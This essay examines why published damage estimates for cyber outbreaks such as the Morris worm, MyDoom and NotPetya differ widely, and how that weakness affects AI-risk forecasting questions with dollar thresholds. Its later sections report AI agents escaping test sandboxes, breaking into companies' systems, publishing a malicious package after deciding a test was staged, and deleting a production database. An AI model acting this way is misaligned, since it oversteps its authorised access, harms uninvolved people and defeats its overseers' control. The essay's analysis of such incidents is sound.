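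Public tallies also leave out real costs. Greenberg described tens of thousands of lorries queuing outside 17 Maersk terminals, some carrying refrigerated food or parts that factories needed that day. The hauliers' wasted time and the spoiled goods wouldn't appear in Maersk's accounts unless it paid compensation. Merck could not fill some vaccine orders, which affected its customers too. Reported losses at ten companies exceed $2 billion. If downstream losses added a few billion more, and many other victims did not disclose theirs, a true total near $10 billion is quite possible.

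Nobody outside the government can check the $10 billion figure or tell what it measures. The White House was condemning Russia when it first described the damage, and had some incentive to make the attack sound as costly as possible. Johansmeyer accepts the figure but calls the wording of the government's announcement hyperbolic. The largest public tally reaches only half the total, even with the highest available figures for Merck, FedEx and Ukraine.

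A direct loss of about $3 billion to $5 billion seems to fit the public evidence best. The lower end allows for losses at the ten companies, losses in Ukraine and some undisclosed losses, and the upper end is close to Johansmeyer's tally. Adding downstream loss could bring the total to $10 billion or well beyond it, but the two models of that loss are too uncertain to show which. The February statement's "billions of dollars" is much easier to defend than the $10 billion figure that replaced it.

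## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The headline figures for the four outbreaks range from $97 million to $10 billion. The table lists each figure beside the lowest and highest totals published for that outbreak.

| Outbreak | Headline figure | First publisher | Method | Losses included | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | $97 million | Computer Virus Industry Association | Hours lost × hourly rates | Downtime, lost productivity and clean-up, including at uninfected machines | $100,000 | $97 million | 970 |
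| Code Red, 2001 | $2.6 billion | Computer Economics | Infected machines × cost per machine | Cleaning, inspection, lost productivity, effect on customers | $2 billion | $2.75 billion | 1.4 |
| Attack on Dyn, 2016 | Up to $110 million | Dynatrace's chief executive, in CNNMoney | Unpublished | Lost revenue and sales | One total only | One total only | None |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | White House, through Wired | Unpublished | Unknown | $592.5 million | $57 billion | 96 |

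The lowest figure for NotPetya covers only seven companies, and the highest is the top of a model's range. The Code Red row leaves out the $1.2 billion that the press reported while the worm was still spreading. Including it would raise the ratio to 2.3.

A low ratio between estimates doesn't mean that anyone knew the damage well. Code Red probably has the lowest ratio because writers copied one firm's estimate. The Dyn attack has no ratio because only one person estimated the total damage.

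Some of the variation in estimates between outbreaks reflects real differences in damage. In 1988, the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. In 2017, Maersk alone had to reinstall 49,000 machines that it needed to run a global shipping business. If the Morris worm cost several million dollars and NotPetya caused $3 billion to $5 billion of direct loss, as the evidence suggests, NotPetya was roughly a thousand times as costly. But published estimates for the Morris worm alone differ by almost the same factor.

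### Errors that multiply

A multiplied estimate can be broken into four parts:

total = machines × cost per machine × scope × added share

Scope is the total loss an analyst counts divided by the direct loss. Added share is the fraction of the cost that victims paid only because of the outbreak. The table shows how far apart two defensible choices can be for each part.

| Part | Low choice | High choice | Ratio |
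|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 359,000 (CAIDA's count of Code Red on one day) | 1 million (Computer Economics' count) | 2.8 |
| Cost per machine | $300 to clean a server | $1,000 to clean a server | 3.3 |
| Scope | $1.8 billion (eight companies hit by NotPetya) | $9.1 billion (the same eight plus one estimate of their customers' losses) | 5.1 |
| Added share | $1.1 billion (Code Red, repair and inspection only) | $2.6 billion (with lost productivity) | 2.4 |

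The last row mostly covers wages, and Cashell and colleagues point out that the employer would generally have paid these anyway. They also note that if a company brings forward a planned upgrade after an attack, an analyst could count the full price, only the cost of buying early, or nothing.

Multiplying the four ratios gives more than 100, which shows how a very large disagreement can build up without anyone making an absurd assumption. The ratios come from different outbreaks, so their product isn't the error in any actual estimate.

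Suppose two analysts study the same worm. The first counts 100,000 machines at $300 each and includes only direct loss, for a total of $30 million. The second counts 300,000 machines at $900 each, for a direct loss of $270 million, then adds downstream loss worth twice that, for a total of $810 million. Each of the three differences triples the estimate, so the second total is 27 times the first.

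Errors can also cancel. If each of the three parts is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent, the total has a 75% chance of being wrong by a factor of three and a 25% chance of being wrong by a factor of 27, which happens when all three errors go the same way. If one analyst's errors were all high and another's were all low, their totals would differ by a factor of 729, which is not far from the factor of 970 for the Morris worm.

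### Reasons to go high or low

Incentives can push several choices in the same direction, so the errors are less likely to cancel. CISA found that security vendors often use national loss totals to urge more spending without showing that their own products would reduce the losses.

Victims have reasons to understate their losses. A company may worry about investors and customers, or fear lawsuits, penalties or further attacks. Cashell and colleagues add that IT staff may hide an incident from their managers to protect their jobs. A company filing an insurance claim, however, has an incentive to overstate its losses. Merck's insured losses were more than six times the $260 million it had disclosed, though the gap doesn't prove that Merck exaggerated.

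Software makers may also prefer low figures. DK Matai, chairman of the British consultancy mi2g, argued in a letter printed in The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon* that some vendors wanted to play down virus damage to avoid liability. Matai was defending his own firm's very high estimate at the time.

### A dataset of 24 events

Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History*, a 2026 survey of large cyber events, is the most systematic attempt to sort through such figures. It compiles 93 estimates from 20 sources for 24 events since 1998. Each event had many victims and, by the estimate he chose, cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. He used $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower threshold added two events. The dataset does not include the Morris worm or the Dyn attack.

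Johansmeyer had no real choice of estimate for ten of the events, because six had a single estimate and four had several identical ones. Another six had estimates fairly close together once he removed outliers, and seven had estimates that differed widely. The last, a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, had only a range of $250 million to "several billion". He read the upper end as $2 billion and chose $1 billion, a process he called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

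Johansmeyer (2026) described how he handled damage estimates in his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*. He used a single estimate where there was only one and usually averaged estimates that were close together. Where they diverged, he compared the credibility of the sources. He excluded outliers "on a common-sense basis", which he acknowledged would make methodological purists cringe.

The dataset also can't show how often two estimates have the same origin. For the Nimda worm, Johansmeyer had $635 million from Yahoo Finance and $1.5 billion from the website Techopedia, saw no good way to choose, and took the higher. The two figures match Computer Economics' original estimate and its later revision. If they came from there, the higher figure was the better choice because it was the revised one, though that wasn't why he chose it.

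The threshold also creates a bias because it applies to estimated losses rather than true ones. An event with an exaggerated estimate can enter the dataset while an equally costly event with a cautious estimate does not. The dataset will therefore tend to contain more overestimates than a random selection of outbreaks would.

### The $80 million for Melissa

Johansmeyer found four estimates of the damage from Melissa, a 1999 email virus. He excluded the FBI's estimate of $80 million as an outlier and chose $1.3 billion from the other three, which ranged from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion.

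The FBI's figure almost certainly comes from the criminal case against David Smith, who had spread the virus. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement with David Smith* (1999), the two sides agreed for sentencing purposes that the loss exceeded $80,000,000. Federal guidelines added offence levels as the loss grew, and the table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 99* ended at "More than $80,000,000", which added 20 levels. An $8 billion loss would have added the same 20 levels as an $81 million loss, so the prosecutors had little reason to calculate the total.

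The $80 million is therefore a minimum, and the true loss could have been $100 million or $1.3 billion. Johansmeyer was right not to average it with estimates of the total, but excluding it doesn't make those estimates any more reliable. If he had accepted $80 million as the total, the loss would have been about $180 million in 2025 prices, and Melissa would not have qualified for the dataset.

The number of infected machines gives some reason to doubt the $1.3 billion estimate. The U.S. Attorney's Office said Melissa had infected more than one million personal computers in North America. At one million computers and $50 an hour for someone's time, $80 million is $80 per computer, or an hour or two of work, and $1.3 billion is $1,300 per computer, or 26 hours. Infections outside North America would lower these per-computer amounts. Disrupted company networks would also have cost money for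 people whose computers were never infected, so a total of several hundred million dollars is possible, but $1.3 billion seems high.

### MyDoom and the firm mi2g

MyDoom, an email virus from early 2004, is the second-largest event in the dataset, at $38 billion, or $72.8 billion in 2025 prices. Johansmeyer had eight estimates. Five were $38 billion, and a sixth, from mi2g, was $38.5 billion. He treated the other two, the ends of a $4 billion to $22 billion range in a Techopedia article, as outliers.

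Both ends of that range resemble estimates from the two firms the press quoted most often. SC Media's *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* reported the lower figure from Computer Economics. The upper figure is close to mi2g's later estimate of $22.6 billion, which appeared in a list of the firm's figures that Donelan quoted in June 2004. The five estimates of $38 billion are probably mi2g's early figure, rounded. The apparent majority of six to two may therefore be one provisional estimate that five writers repeated, against a rival firm's figure and mi2g's revision.

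The figure of $38.5 billion lasted only a short time even at mi2g:

| Date in 2004 | mi2g's estimate for MyDoom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of February | $38.5 billion | The Register |
| Mid-February | $61.8 billion to $75.6 billion | The Irish Times |
| 26 February | $69.7 billion to $85.2 billion | Redmond Channel Partner |
| By June | $22.6 billion | Donelan |

The two estimates from later in February appeared in The Irish Times' *Hackers are still wreaking havoc with MyDoom virus* and Redmond Channel Partner's *NetSky.C Variant Pushes NetSky Family Up Malware Damage List* (2004). The second covered the whole MyDoom "family", so the fall to $22.6 billion may partly reflect a narrower definition.

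The width of the ranges is also suspicious. In both, the ends are almost exactly 10% below and above the midpoint, as they are in mi2g's ranges for SoBig, for NetSky and for all digital damage in 2004. A measured margin of error would differ from one outbreak to another, so the firm was probably adding and subtracting a fixed 10%. That margin was clearly too small for MyDoom, whose estimate roughly doubled in less than a month.

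Vmyths, a website that criticised exaggerated virus stories, made a related complaint about the firm's estimate of worldwide digital damage for 2004. The range, $456,134,500,000 to $557,497,700,000, implies that the firm knew each end to the nearest $100,000.

Like Computer Economics, mi2g kept its model private. According to Loose Wire Blog's *It was bound to happen, and it always pays to be first*, the inputs included lost productivity, managers' time, recovery and software upgrades. The firm's totals for digital attacks also covered reputational damage and falls in share prices. Computer Economics left out such items, at least in the later study described in Avasant's *Annual Worldwide Economic Damages from Malware Exceed $13 Billion*. That study put the direct cost of all malware in 2004 at $17.5 billion, less than half of what mi2g had attributed to MyDoom alone by the start of February.

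mi2g's figures were higher for only some outbreaks. If a wider scope were the reason, they should have been higher for all of them. The table compares the two firms' estimates, mostly from the report by Cashell and colleagues, with the figures Johansmeyer chose.

| Outbreak | Computer Economics | mi2g | mi2g ÷ Computer Economics | Johansmeyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | $1.10 billion | $30.91 billion | 28 | $37 billion |
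| Klez | $0.75 billion | $14.89 billion | 20 | $18.9 billion |
| MyDoom | $4 billion | $38.5 billion | 9.6 | $38 billion |
| Melissa | $1.10 billion | $1.11 billion | 1.0 | $1.3 billion |
| Love Bug | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion | 1.0 | $15 billion |
| Nimda | $1.50 billion | $0.68 billion | 0.5 | $1.5 billion |

Matai conceded that damage calculation was "not an exact science at all" but said it could work very well as a relative indicator. However, the firms in the table also disagree about relative damage. SoBig cost 3.5 times as much as the Love Bug by mi2g's figures and an eighth as much by Computer Economics' figures, so at least one firm must have been badly wrong about the relative cost of the two outbreaks.

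The estimate for MyDoom drew immediate criticism. Vmyths' *Absurd MyDoom damage values* (2004) called it "completely absurd" and noted that it equalled 40% of the damage to New York City on 11 September 2001. Matai objected that critics were comparing a worldwide figure with American ones. That is fair, but his own breakdown put the damage in the United States at $12.2 billion to $15.0 billion, still about a seventh of the damage to New York.

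Matai's breakdown by country also looks wrong. It put the damage in Britain, where mi2g was based, at $10.3 billion to $12.7 billion. That was almost as much as in the United States and about 13 times as much as in Germany, which had a larger economy than Britain. It seems more likely that mi2g had more data from Britain and extrapolated too little, or too much, from it than that MyDoom hit Britain unusually hard.

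The number of infections doesn't support mi2g's estimate either. Network Associates, an antivirus company, estimated that MyDoom had infected 500,000 PCs. Computer Economics' $4 billion would then be $8,000 per infected PC, and mi2g's $38.5 billion would be $77,000. The count was probably too low for the whole outbreak, and the virus also cost money at uninfected machines, because at one point it was in one of every ten emails. But even with ten million infections, mi2g's estimate would be $3,850 per infection, well above the figure for Code Red.

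Johansmeyer knew that mi2g was controversial, but he thought the context of its estimates suggested that a method existed, and he took other experts' criticism of the firm as perhaps the best sign of its credibility. Criticism shows that people noticed mi2g, but not that its figures were right. He trusted Computer Economics less, partly because its estimates were outliers, though they may have been outliers only because so many writers had repeated mi2g's figures. He also called mi2g the only expert source available for Klez, but Cashell and colleagues had published the rival estimate of $750 million in 2004.

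Johansmeyer chose figures at or near mi2g's for MyDoom, SoBig, Klez and Swen, which make up about 57% of the dataset's inflation-adjusted total of roughly $356 billion. Adding Mimail and Yaha, whose single estimates also seem to come from mi2g, raises the share to 68%.

### Whether flawed data are better than none

Johansmeyer acknowledges these weaknesses, and in an earlier version of the dataset he described information about the sources' methods as "virtually non-existent". He argues that people were already debating the cost of cyberattacks without any figures, and that imperfect data are "a small price to pay for a new starting point". He published the underlying estimates so that other researchers could make different choices.

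He also argues that exaggeration would not undermine his main conclusion that widespread cyberattacks cost less than people fear. The worst year in the dataset, 2003, came to just over $130 billion, compared with $320 billion for natural disasters in 2024. If the cyber figures are too high, the true gap is even larger. This is a good argument for that conclusion, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular outbreak cost more or less than a given sum.

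The argument is weaker for his other conclusion, that losses have fallen steeply since 2004. Among events with widely diverging estimates, he chose figures at or near the top of the range for the five up to 2004, totalling $110.4 billion, and near the bottom for the two recent ones, MOVEit and CrowdStrike, totalling $2.7 billion. By these figures, the early events cost 41 times as much as the recent ones. With the lowest figures for the early events and the highest for the recent ones, the ratio would be only 2.4.

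The decline may still be real, because Johansmeyer had better evidence for the recent events. MOVEit was a mass data theft in 2023 through a flaw in file-transfer software. The published estimates, up to $15.8 billion, came from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165 each. Johansmeyer tested this method on the reinsurer Wilton Re, whose 1.2 million stolen records implied a loss of $198 million, or nearly 80% of its annual life and health premiums. The company had announced no such loss. Insurers told him that insured losses from MOVEit were about $700 million and total losses were under $1 billion.

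He also has some reason to prefer low figures, because he is a reinsurance broker and argues in his research that exaggerated fears keep capital out of cyber insurance. He discloses both, and his choice of high estimates for the early events suggests that neither determined his results.

### CrowdStrike and the state of measurement

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Malware did not cause the crashes, but they show how well analysts can now estimate the cost of a sudden, widespread computer failure. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber risk, put the loss at $5.4 billion. Its competitor Cyence estimated $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. The highest figure is 5.4 times the lowest, a much smaller gap than for MyDoom.

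The two firms may disagree by more than this suggests, because Parametrix's report covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Including everyone else would presumably raise its total.

In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's estimate, partly because $5.4 billion would make the outage costlier than the 2017 WannaCry attack, after adjusting for inflation. But the WannaCry figure also came from Cyence, so the comparison isn't an independent test of which firm was right.

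His other reason was that insurers had told him the total loss was not far above the insured loss. Four published ranges for the insured loss ran from $300 million to $1.5 billion. To estimate the total from the insured loss, an analyst has to assume what share insurance covered. The table starts from an insured loss of $500 million. The NotPetya share uses figures from the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*.

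| Assumed insured share | Basis | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A general estimate from research on cyber insurance | $5 billion |
| 30% | NotPetya (nearly $3 billion of $10 billion) | $1.7 billion |
| 70% | MOVEit ($700 million of at most $1 billion) | $0.7 billion |

The first row is close to Parametrix's estimate and the second matches Cyence's, so the choice of one percentage could explain the entire disagreement. The 30% figure is doubtful too, because it depends on the White House's total for NotPetya. If NotPetya cost $4.9 billion, insurance covered about 60%.

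Measurement does seem to have improved for events like this outage. Insurers now have claims to count, and several firms publish competing estimates within weeks. But the outage was also easy to measure because it had a known cause and date, and its victims had little reason to hide that they had installed a routine update, whereas malware victims often have reason to hide an infection.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates of yearly damage and found that they still ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate, based on victim surveys and security spending figures, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval is much narrower than the range of the 27 estimates, but its top is still ten times its bottom, even though it excludes business interruption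 and other indirect costs.

Copying errors also persist. Lukosiute and colleagues put the high estimate for WannaCry at $10 billion and cite an article by Johansmeyer, whose usual figure for WannaCry is $4 billion. They may have confused WannaCry with NotPetya. Johansmeyer's own article on the recent events gives their combined cost as "$8–$10 billion" in a highlighted line, but the main text drops the dash and gives "$810 billion", which is about a hundred times too large.

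The dataset has no event from 2025. Johansmeyer mentions that year's attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as a large loss but excludes it because it had only one direct victim.

### Adjusting for inflation and the size of the economy

Adjusting for inflation removes some of the gap between outbreaks' costs. Johansmeyer uses a flat 3% a year, which turns McAfee's $97 million estimate for the 1988 Morris worm into about $229 million in 2017 dollars. Another option is to scale the loss with US GDP, which was about $5.2 trillion in 1988 and, according to CISA, $19.52 trillion in 2017.

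| Measure | Morris worm (McAfee) | NotPetya (White House) | NotPetya ÷ Morris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dollars | $97 million | $10 billion | 103 |
| 2017 prices | $229 million | $10 billion | 44 |
| Same share of US GDP in 2017 | $364 million | $10 billion | 27 |

A loss's share of GDP also depends on which economy it is compared with. NotPetya's $10 billion in losses was about 0.05% of US GDP, but the losses were worldwide, so their share of the world economy was smaller. Ukraine's estimated loss was only $560 million, but that was 0.5% of its GDP.

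Neither adjustment changes the ratio between estimates for a single outbreak, because each multiplies all of that outbreak's estimates by the same number. The highest figure for the Morris worm is still 970 times the lowest. In dollars, though, the gap between the $4 billion and $38.5 billion estimates for MyDoom grows from $34.5 billion in the original prices to about $66 billion in Johansmeyer's 2025 prices.

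CISA decided not to adjust losses for inflation in its review, because costs can build up over several years and the sources didn't say when victims had paid them. Not knowing the dates would cause only a small error. At 3% annual inflation, dating a cost two years too early changes the adjusted figure by about 6%.

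## AI forecasting questions that use a damage threshold

The weaknesses of these estimates also affect AI forecasting questions that use a damage threshold, because a resolver needs the same kind of total to decide whether the threshold was met. The resolver also has to decide whether an AI system caused the loss and, for some questions, whether anyone still controlled the system.

### Malfunction questions on Metaculus

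The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* resolves Yes if an event causes at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 prices. The combined forecast from 136 people was 80% in January 2025, and it was still 80% that November. A second version raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Its forecast rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The rise is a weak signal because only about 40 people had taken part, and the middle half of the earlier forecasts ranged from 8% to 60%.

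The LessWrong post *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* contains an early draft of the $1 billion question that covered any event "precipitated by AI". A reader brought up MCAS, the flight-control software blamed for more than 100 deaths on Boeing aircraft, and asked how much AI a similar system would need before a crash counted. The reader also wanted to separate an untrustworthy AI from one that performed reasonably well but was used badly.

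The final version requires an AI system to malfunction by behaving unexpectedly. The event doesn't count if a human ordered it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The negligence rule could exclude many events, since investigators of a costly AI failure will often conclude that someone should have monitored the system more closely.

Fixing the threshold in 2021 prices also matters more each year. At 3% annual inflation, a $1 billion threshold rises to about $1.16 billion in 2026 and $1.34 billion in 2031, so a loss of $1.2 billion would meet it in 2026 but not in 2031.

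Much of Metaculus' 80% forecast may depend on damage estimates rather than deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey covered events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happens by then, a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, far below Metaculus' 80% for almost the same period. A malfunction that killed 100 people would count under both sets of criteria. The two groups may simply disagree about AI, but if their views are similar, most of the gap must come from events that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people.

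### A disaster "widely attributed" to AI

The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters' final estimate was 0.5%, and the question resolved No on 15 January 2025.

The words "widely attributed" mean the resolver doesn't have to prove AI was responsible, but they don't specify who has to believe it, and the resolver would still need a figure for the cost. A disaster in late 2024 might also have had no accepted cause by the deadline, since the US government took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. The final forecast was 0.5%, so probably no event was a serious candidate, and the result doesn't show how well the wording would have worked in a disputed case.

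The same users wrote a companion question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property*, which at one point had a median forecast of 5%. The cost of such a theft would have been even harder to establish, because the owner of a stolen design still has the design, and the loss depends on how much business a rival later takes with it.

### Manifold's $100 million question

The Manifold question on whether a loss-of-control incident would cause over $100 million of damage in 2026 stood at 22% on 19 April 2026 and at 25% on 9 May, when it had 26 traders. The question's description is labelled as AI-written, and parts of it contradict each other.

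The Manifold question defines loss of control as an AI system operating in ways its developers did not intend, evading human oversight, or behaving "autonomously in harmful ways". The first criterion would cover an ordinary bug, but a later passage contrasts "true loss of control" with hallucinations and poor design, which developers don't intend either. The question resolves No if the system was operating as designed or if people misused it.

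It is just as unclear which financial losses count. The background text mentions the chatbot answer that erased $100 billion of shareholder value and says that most documented incidents caused less than $100 million in damages. The criteria count "economic harm from market disruptions" but don't mention share prices. If a fall in share value counts, the threshold is very low for a large company. A firm worth $1 trillion loses $100 million when its shares fall by 0.01%, which can happen within minutes on an ordinary day.

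The same text cites a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which AI-related incidents cost companies more than $4.4 million on average. About 23 losses of that size would reach $100 million. It isn't clear whether one faulty AI update that hurt 23 companies would count as one incident or 23.

"Damages" can also mean money awarded by a court. EconoFact reports that in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Manifold's rules allow court documents as evidence, but an award can include punitive damages as well as compensation, so it may be much larger than the actual loss.

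Someone has to document the incident publicly by 31 December 2026. A reader asked whether an incident from before the question opened would count if it came to light later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counts. The rules don't specify whether the damage figure must also exist by the deadline. NotPetya's $10 billion figure appeared almost 14 months after the attack.

### Manifold's $1 billion or 100 lives

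Manifold's question on $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths has a separate answer for each year. On 30 October 2025, traders gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. Each death counts as $10 million of losses, so 40 deaths with $600 million of damage would be enough. The same event would not count on Metaculus, where deaths and losses have separate thresholds and neither would be met.

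The rules exclude a fall in a company's share price caused by harm to its reputation, and a market crash that soon recovers. They are less precise about other losses. One qualifying example is an AI-led cyberattack that causes a significant outage of a widely used service such as Gmail. But the attack on Dyn made many popular services unreachable for hours, and the only published total for its damage is $110 million. A similar attack by an AI might match the example but fall below the threshold, and a resolver would have to choose between them.

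The disputes in the comments are mostly about what caused the damage. One reader suggested that the CrowdStrike outage might already qualify if someone had used ChatGPT to write the faulty code. The question's author was hesitant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. If such cases don't count, the outage would not qualify whether it cost $1.7 billion or $5.4 billion.

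The Manifold and Metaculus questions could resolve in opposite ways for the same event. The Manifold question's author considered it a clear Yes if an AI caused a disaster while people neglected the checks their contract required, but the Metaculus question excludes negligence. If a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to the AI, the event counts for the Manifold question but not for the Metaculus one.

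For borderline events, the author planned to resolve the year as N/A, which cancels all bets. A trader objected that this would take away profits people had already made, and proposed resolving to a percentage instead. The author was willing to consider 50% but thought anything finer would be too subjective.

### Carlini's three-day window

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website how many thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, an AI system would cause within a three-day period. Manifold has a copy of the question for 2027. In December 2025, that copy showed a 64% chance of a result below 0.1 (100 deaths or $100 million) and about a 15% chance of a result above 1 (1,000 deaths or $1 billion).

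The page also showed an expected value of 142, or $142 billion. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% chance of a result above 100, so results in that range would have to average almost 3,000, or about $3 trillion. Only three people had traded, so the expected value probably reflects how the website handles its top category more than anyone's considered opinion.

The AI must be the "primary cause", which Carlini compares to being legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse would count if an AI designed the bridge and no human checked the design, but not if an engineer signed off on it. Deaths that self-driving cars cause in three days would be added together, whereas Manifold's $1 billion question covers only a single event.

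A three-day window is sensible for counting deaths in crashes but suits cyberattacks badly. NotPetya wiped computers quickly, yet FedEx's European subsidiary was still handling some operations manually six weeks later. A resolver who counted only costs incurred in the first three days would leave out most of the repairs and lost business. Including all later costs caused by those three days would mean waiting months for companies' accounts.

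Carlini (2025) asked each reader for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Almost everyone whose range included a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also included zero. Many people who gave low answers argued that nobody would connect AI directly to large critical infrastructure within six years. Carlini had not yet resolved any of the questions and thought he might start in 2026.

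The table lists what each question's wording leaves unspecified. The Manifold questions have no rule for conflicting estimates. On Metaculus, an administrator could declare the question Ambiguous.

| Question | Which losses count | Whose estimate | By what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI malfunction, $1 billion or $200 billion | "Economic damage" could include downstream loss | An administrator would have to choose | The event must come before 2032, but an estimate could come later |
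| Metaculus: infrastructure disaster, $1 billion | "Costing" could mean repairs only or all economic effects | "Widely attributed" applies to the cause, not the cost | People had to blame AI before 2025, but a cost estimate could come later |
| Manifold: loss of control, $100 million | Falls in share value are unclear | Databases, filings, court documents and news reports all count equally | The deadline for documenting the incident may not apply to the damage figure |
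| Manifold: $1 billion or 100 lives | Downstream loss is unclear | The rules name no source | The rules set no date for the estimate |
| Carlini: three-day damage | The rules list no types of loss | The rules name no source | "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year |

### Control lost at little recorded cost

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from an isolated environment where they were working on a cybersecurity test. They reached Hugging Face's production database, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

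Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached real systems, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) also reported. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

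OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also exploited a flaw and entered a company's internal system during testing. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By late August, AI developers and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

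There doesn't seem to be a published cost for any of these break-ins. Cleaning the 15 computers would have cost $15,000 at $1,000 each, the figure Computer Economics used for an expensive server in 2001. The Hugging Face intrusion surely cost more, because staff had to contain it and reconstruct thousands of actions. But at $50 an hour, $100 million would pay for two million hours of work, or about 1,000 people for a year. Unless Hugging Face's customers also had large costs, the total was almost certainly far below the threshold.

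Manifold's criteria require a single incident to cost more than $100 million, so the costs of separate incidents can't be added together to reach the threshold. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 20,000 and each cost $5,000, they would total $100 million, but none would meet the criteria.

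It is debatable whether these cases count as loss of control. Anthropic first described its incidents as a misunderstanding with the partners who ran the tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but they set no limits on which systems it could enter. IST found no real-time monitoring in any of the cases it examined, including Hugging Face's, so a Metaculus administrator might attribute them to human negligence. However, nobody had authorised the models to enter these companies' systems, and in the Hugging Face case the models had to find and exploit several flaws to get out of the test environment.

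IST rated the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* bases the lower levels on what an AI system does and where it does it, and "measurable harm" appears only at Level 4, so IST could assess the incidents without knowing what they cost.

The same OECD entry also covers a New Mexico court's order for Meta to pay $567 million over harm to children's mental health, which has nothing to do with loss of control. A resolver searching incident databases for AI events above $100 million might therefore find a break-in by an AI model and an unrelated nine-figure sum on the same page.

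Accidents outside testing can also lack a cost figure. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but gives no cost figure. As with Dyn, much of the harm fell on customers, who had no obligation to report it.

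### Great cost without control lost

An incident can involve AI and cause large financial losses even when people direct it throughout. For example, hackers could hijack a cryptocurrency exchange's AI tool and use it for one step in a $6 billion theft, while planning the theft themselves and carrying out every other step without AI.

The theft would be 60 times Manifold's $100 million threshold. It would also fit part of the criteria, because a hijacked tool operates in ways its developers did not intend and the exchange would have lost control of it. But the people who took control would be using the tool for their own purposes, so the rule against human misuse should make the answer No. Without that rule, a question about loss of control could resolve Yes because of a theft by people who had tricked the tool.

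The $1 billion Manifold question would instead depend on its requirement that the attack would not have been possible without AI. The resolver would have to decide whether the hackers could have completed the one step that used AI without it. The size of the loss would not help to settle this, and outsiders might never learn the answer.

The damage from an AI error can also be easy to measure in dollars when no AI has escaped human control. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because of faulty code that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), the code drastically undervalued a token, which triggered mass liquidations, or forced sales of borrowers' assets. This figure is much more exact than any available for Hugging Face.

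People could cause much larger losses using AI that follows their instructions. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed 17 to 21 experts and forecasters per round about worms that destroy or encrypt data. The median expert's expected damage for 2026 was about $15 billion without further AI progress, but $67 billion if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful exploits such worms need. Halstead and Righetti considered the $15 billion baseline implausibly high because it was about ten times what past outbreaks implied.

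One survey question set a threshold of $10 billion in damage from a single worm. NotPetya would just reach it by the White House's estimate, but not by Johansmeyer's $4.9 billion.

Some question writers avoid the mismatch by dropping loss of control from the criteria. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which stood at 21% in April 2026, covers harm from an agent that company insiders activated without malicious intent. It doesn't matter how closely the agent followed its instructions. After a comment about buggy code, the author added that the agent must take the damaging action itself, so damage from code that a human approved doesn't count.

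The company must be worth more than $10 billion and must go bankrupt, lose half its market value, or suffer damage with "a clear objective monetary value over $1 billion". This wording more accurately describes what a damage threshold measures. But few malware damage estimates above $1 billion have been clear or objective, so the resolver would often have to rely on the other two tests.

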